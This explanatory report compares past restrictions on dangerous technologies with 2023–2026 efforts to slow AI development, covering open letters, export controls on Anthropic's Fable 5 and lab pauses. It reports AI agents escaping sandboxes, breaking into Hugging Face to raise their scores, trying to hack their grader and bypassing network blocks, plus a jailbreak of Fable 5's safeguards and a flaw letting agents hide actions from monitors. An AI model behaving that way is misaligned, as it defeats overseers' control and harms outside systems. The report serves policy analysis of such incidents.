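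The National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the laboratories it funded, and scientists then found ways around them. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The rules for human genes were so strict that Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to work at Porton Down, a British military laboratory with the necessary containment. Genentech, a young Californian company, built its gene from chemicals, a method the rules treated much more leniently, and made human insulin first.

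In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university had refused permission. He lost his post as head of department and several federal grants.

The Soviet military was starting to apply the same techniques to weapons while Western scientists paused. The pause made little difference because it lasted only months and Soviet biology was years behind.

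### The cases compared

| Technology | Scarce input? | Value | Ease of hiding it | Delay | Who broke the rule, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No; germs multiply | Some military, no commercial | Easy | None in the Soviet Union; 57 years so far in the United States | The Soviet government, at home |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Very high military | Hard for long | Decades for most countries | North Korea at home; Khan's suppliers in Dubai and Malaysia |
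| Human cloning | Human eggs and skilled staff | Low | Fairly easy | 30 years since Dolly | Nobody known |
| Edited or altered embryos | Human eggs and skilled staff | Low so far | Fairly easy | About six years from the invention of the CRISPR editing tool to He's twins; hardly anyone since | He in China; Zhang got around American rules through Mexico |
| Strong encryption | No | High military and commercial | Very easy | Several years for ordinary customers, none for determined users | People who posted code online from America; others worked legally in Australia and Canada |
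| Recombinant DNA | No, but few people had the skills | High commercial, some military | Easy | Seven months for the paused experiments | Nobody known during the pause; Cline later, in Israel and Italy |

The governments that broke weapons treaties did most of the work at home, where they could keep it secret. The people who went abroad had small projects that needed only a workshop, a clinic or a few programmers. None of these cases involved a large industry moving abroad, as Bitcoin mining did when China banned it. Several of the havens were well-governed countries whose rules happened to differ.

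### How often people leave valuable technologies alone

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argued in *The future of AI is already written* that the path of technology is fixed and people can only choose whether to join in. Drago called this determinism in *Technocalvinism* and replied that societies can favour some technologies over others.

Grace lists technologies that caution has slowed, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and much medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections killed about 300,000 Americans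 a year.

Such delays show that progress isn't automatic, but they don't show that anyone can stop it deliberately. Once governments understood in the 1940s how valuable penicillin was, they produced it on a huge scale within a few years.

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, looks for deliberate restraint. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied:

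| Technology | What people gave up | What held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion | Climate scientists and campaigners opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Bans, and safety rules that raised American building costs tenfold |
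| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | Over a month of faster vaccination, worth billions or trillions | Medical ethics boards |

These sums are comparable to the AI industry's, but Korzekwa notes that nobody could have collected most of the money. If a country cooled the planet, the whole world would share the benefit, and a drug company that tested its vaccine sooner might not have sold any more of it. AI companies charge their customers directly, so these cases are weaker evidence about AI than their totals suggest.

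The norms also have limits. After the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on discussing sunlight reflection in 2006, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, which had no rule against it. Mexico announced a ban within weeks of the news.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected a wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and several space-based missile defences. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

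Cost or quarrels between officials, rather than caution, stopped some of the projects Maas studied. He suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, though electric cars also had poor batteries. He finds only a few cases in which people held back mainly because of risks, treaties or public pressure. Still, he concludes that restraint has been more common than most people at the time expected.

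### What the record leaves out

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint has worked because they forget the dangerous weapons that nobody built. When a government abandons a technology, historians may also assume that it would never have worked.

Secret programmes distort the record in the other direction, by making restrictions look more successful than they were. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, the Biological Weapons Convention might look like a success today. Declassified American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s is "meager and often of dubious value", according to historians whose work the Federation of American Scientists summarises. South Africa revealed its nuclear bombs only in 1993, after it had destroyed them. Nobody can rule out that a child has been cloned, because the child would look like any other.

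The size of this error depends on how visible the technology is. Satellites and seismometers would detect most nuclear tests, so the count of nuclear-armed countries is probably close to right. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a germ laboratory. A count of large AI data centres would be fairly reliable, but a count of research projects on forbidden methods would miss many.

### Where AI fits

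AI is most like nuclear weapons in that it depends on a scarce input, advanced chips. But anyone with a model's weights can copy the model at almost no cost, which a buyer can't do with a bomb. Khan's customers received drawings and parts and still had years of work ahead of them, while someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have the finished product.

Once a model's weights are public, encryption is the better precedent. PGP spread in days, and no government recalled it. But PGP ran on any home computer and the largest AI models don't, so governments could still make it hard to run those models at large scale.

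AI resembles biological weapons in that the same skills have peaceful and military uses, and small laboratories are hard to detect. But when Nixon gave up biological weapons, his government thought they had little military use, and companies had no products to lose. American and Chinese leaders both think AI will matter enormously to their militaries and economies.

The pause on recombinant DNA research is the most appealing model for AI researchers, because scientists raised the alarm themselves and their rivals complied. But the pause came before there was an industry. Genentech was founded in 1976, a year after it ended, so nobody had to justify stopping work to shareholders. AI companies have shareholders, data centres to pay for and rivals who can take their customers. Cloning is even less like AI, since most people find it repellent and hardly anyone wants to buy it.

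Maas lists features that made it easier for a country to give up a technology on its own: a long development period with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. He thinks AI mostly lacks these features. AI developers earn money from each new model while they build the next, and hundreds of millions of people use their products.

None of the successful restrictions took away something already as widely used as AI. The encryption controls came closest, and they lasted only about five years after the web became commercial. A halt that let people keep their existing AI models would burden customers less than the encryption controls did, but it would burden the investors funding new models far more.

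## What happened when companies and governments tried to slow AI

The histories of germ weapons and encryption are indirect evidence about AI, but AI now has a short record of its own. Since 2023, campaigners, companies and governments have tried several times to slow it down. Some of them stopped something for a while, and what they stopped depended mostly on what they already controlled.

### Letters, signatures and a lawsuit

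The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI developer to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose the pause if developers wouldn't agree to one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

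No company paused AI development because of the open letter, and no government imposed a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was already training its next model, Gemini, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so for a few months OpenAI was doing roughly what the signatories wanted, but for its own reasons.

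Dario Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He writes that models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. A company could always argue that its current models are too limited for a slowdown to be useful, but Amodei did eventually decide that the time for one had come.

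In 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed an appeal of their own. They have far more power over AI development than the public does. The MIRI treaty estimates that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. If that is right, a refusal to work by even a few hundred of the right people would badly disrupt training. But signing an appeal is much easier than refusing to work, and none of the companies that suspended training that year gave the appeal as a reason.

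On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Unlike a letter, the suit could lead to a court order to stop. But the order would bind only these American companies, so Chinese developers could continue. The case also gives executives a reason to keep quiet about dangers, because their warnings are now being used against them. Google released a new model six days after the suit was filed.

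### What Italy and Washington could switch off

Italy's privacy regulator had more success in 2023, when its order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that bypass online blocks. The regulator had power over a service to Italian customers and got the privacy changes it wanted, but it didn't try to slow training in America, which was outside its power.

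The US government is in a much stronger position because the leading developers are American. In June 2026 it took the world's best publicly available model offline within a few hours.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations working on cyber defence could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 point out security holes in software despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a hole, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly phoned the Trump administration about the findings.

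On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreigners from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter contained no specific details of the danger, though officials told the company verbally about a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

Officials didn't publish the letter or say which law they were using. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control act as the most likely one. That act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for anything that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such "is-informed" letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers,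 but never so broadly. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the government can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export, under a rule known as a deemed export control. The Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from this rule to avoid hurting American business.

Anthropic obeyed, but objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to everybody would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It then tried the Amazon researchers' examples on other models. Several weaker models found the same security holes, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration,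 even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

So the government was keeping foreigners away from an ability they could get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and officials couldn't know within three days whether one narrow trick would lead to a more dangerous one. But the later tests supported Anthropic's position. According to the company, government researchers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

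The episode ended with a deal between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them. The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

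Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. Politics may have played a part, but officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. OpenAI did so, but warned that this shouldn't become the norm.

Muhammad Amir argues in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that the world can no longer pause AI. He cites the Fable episode as evidence, noting that Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone and that rival systems could already do what worried the government. He sees the same pattern in American chip controls, because within a year the Chinese company SMIC was making the kind of advanced phone chips that the controls were supposed to prevent.

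His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that taking one model away doesn't remove an ability that other models share. A government that wanted to remove the ability would have to act against all of them. The other American companies could have received identical letters by the end of the week, but Moonshot would have ignored its letter. The order also reached foreign staff, which suggests that officials have a power they haven't yet used on purpose. Many AI researchers in America are foreigners, so a company that had to keep them away from its best models would find its research much harder.

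Critics said the shutdown gave Chinese developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, but it must have started training that model well before June 12. The shutdown may even have hurt Chinese companies, since anyone distilling Fable 5 through resellers lost access to it for 19 days.

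### Why OpenAI stopped twice

The companies' own pauses began with an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. The AI agents worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, but they found a flaw in the internal service that supplied approved software and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, to look for material related to the test, and took information that helped them score higher, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

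Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the agents' behaviour alarmed Amodei. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He expects that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He says similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

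OpenAI immediately suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of hacking that the company's own rules class as critical. It now monitors its agents with automated investigators, which use roughly 20% as much compute as the work they are watching.

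OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance this kind of safety work and to prepare for the same development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A second escape followed on September 20. OpenAI had asked an agent to find obscure information without using the internet. When ordinary searches failed, the agent began probing its restrictions. The network blocked its first attempt to contact a public chatbot, but the agent found another way to reach it, tested it with a simple question about France, and sent it 18 requests for help with the task. The automatic shutdown didn't work. Staff ended the test by hand two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

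OpenAI suspended all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of those models with tools. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

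OpenAI didn't need its rivals' agreement for any of this, and didn't wait for it. Its agents were breaking out of its own computers, and a company has good reason to fix that whatever anybody else is doing. This is close to the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model in which the danger is high enough that a leader gains by slowing down alone. The model also helps explain why the pause was short. OpenAI was fixing a particular fault, and once it believed it had done so, it no longer had that reason to wait.

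OpenAI announced the September pause while it was in force, but outsiders learned only on October 23 that training had resumed three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes.

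Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September escape. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common rules. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are good enough (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model.

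They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity wouldn't weaken as training methods improved, because it measures the model's performance rather than the computation used to train it. But perplexity mainly reflects the first stage of training. Much recent progress comes from later stages, which can make a model far better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. That is presumably why they want other tests as well.

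### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

The first of Amodei's two essays on pacing, published in September, sets out three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments, since some of this coordination would be legally difficult.
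3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". By mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in, though on narrower terms than the essay suggested. Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow cuts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the promise hasn't been fully kept in practice, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

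In the second essay, from the end of November, Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a pace for the frontier as a whole. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. That would close the gap in the EU's AI Act, which mostly exempts models that a company keeps for its own use.

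As a speed limit, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. If a company finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its capability researchers on the older model for about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait for two thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait for nearly all of it. The two-week wait is therefore closer to a trial of the policy than a real slowdown.

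Anthropic also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved more than 100 extra people to safety projects and began building restricted computer clusters to protect its model weights from theft. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new advanced models while its safeguards catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

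Tech Trenches doubts that any of this should be called a "pause". Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, as a business risk in the filing for its stock market listing. It also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay. The rule on waiting exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

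Most of this is fair, though METR staff inside Anthropic could presumably tell whether training had begun. The blog's author also accepts that something changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Critics also say the leading companies would gain from the rules they ask for. Economists call this regulatory capture, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar. A leading company has an interest in a law that makes everyone move at the same speed, and Anthropic had the top-ranked public model in mid-November. Rules with high fixed costs also hurt small companies more than large ones.

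The accusation that AI companies want regulation for their own protection fits some rules better than others. Mandatory audits might well entrench the biggest companies. A waiting period on models that advance the frontier would do the opposite if "the frontier" meant the best in the industry, because it would slow only the leader. Amodei also says that AI laws should leave companies liable for the harm they cause, and that states should be free to go further than Congress. Those would be odd requests from a company that mainly wanted protection. Amodei mentions the accusation himself, along with those of hype and "doomerism", but nothing he says could probably settle it. Anthropic has given up some revenue, which is better evidence of its motives than his statements.

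### How long anything stopped

| Who acted | What stopped | For how long | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy regulator, 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks | OpenAI kept serving other countries |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Rivals closed much of the gap |
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | All use of Fable 5 | 19 days | Rivals kept selling; OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at first |
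| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its best models | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of its next model's training | At least six weeks | Google and OpenAI released new models |

Google is the clearest example of a rival carrying on. The head of Google DeepMind had backed pacing in September, but Google's November 18 model release was its fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. Releases are only a rough guide to the pace of training, since a company may finish a model months before releasing it. Still, Google had announced no comparable pause in training.

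None of these stops lasted long enough to test whether a careful developer gets overtaken by a reckless one. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart and that China is six to 12 months behind them, so a six-week stop uses up only part of either lead. The Mythos delay is the best available evidence. In October Amodei wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that holding the model back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The rivals best placed to benefit were American companies, which have safety teams and answer to the same government, rather than the bad actors that the haven argument warns about.

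### What governments agreed

Trump refused to slow AI down, but on September 29 he and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman signed for OpenAI, whose best models were still switched off. The other five companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to see that problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-regulation". The signatories set no penalties and didn't say who would choose the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), though they acknowledged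 that it might make sense to turn the promises into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.

None of the four promises limits how fast anyone may develop AI. They could still matter because of what happened in June. Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary testing scheme, and McGuire thought the letter made that scheme mandatory in practice. A company that ignores the September accord faces no fine, but it knows that officials can take away its best model in an afternoon. That power is quick but arbitrary, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases only through a public process set out in law.

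Beijing responded to Amodei's proposal by complaining of a Cold War approach. He had asked China to accept limits while urging Washington to deny it advanced chips, so the refusal is weak evidence of how China would respond to an even-handed offer. Chinese experts have mostly argued for keeping AI under human control without pausing it. That is a natural position for a country that is behind, because a pause would preserve the American lead, while better control would not set China back against the US.

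Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Washington and Beijing agreed only on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline does not slow AI development, but it could carry reports of escapes like OpenAI's. Scott Singer thinks similar incidents at Chinese companies might change Beijing's position. It is unclear whether either government would report an incident that embarrassed it.

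Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of it. His office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Like the White House accord, the compact so far sets no limit on the pace of AI development, which may make it acceptable to countries that reject a slowdown. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter, although a parliamentary committee asked for the law in September.
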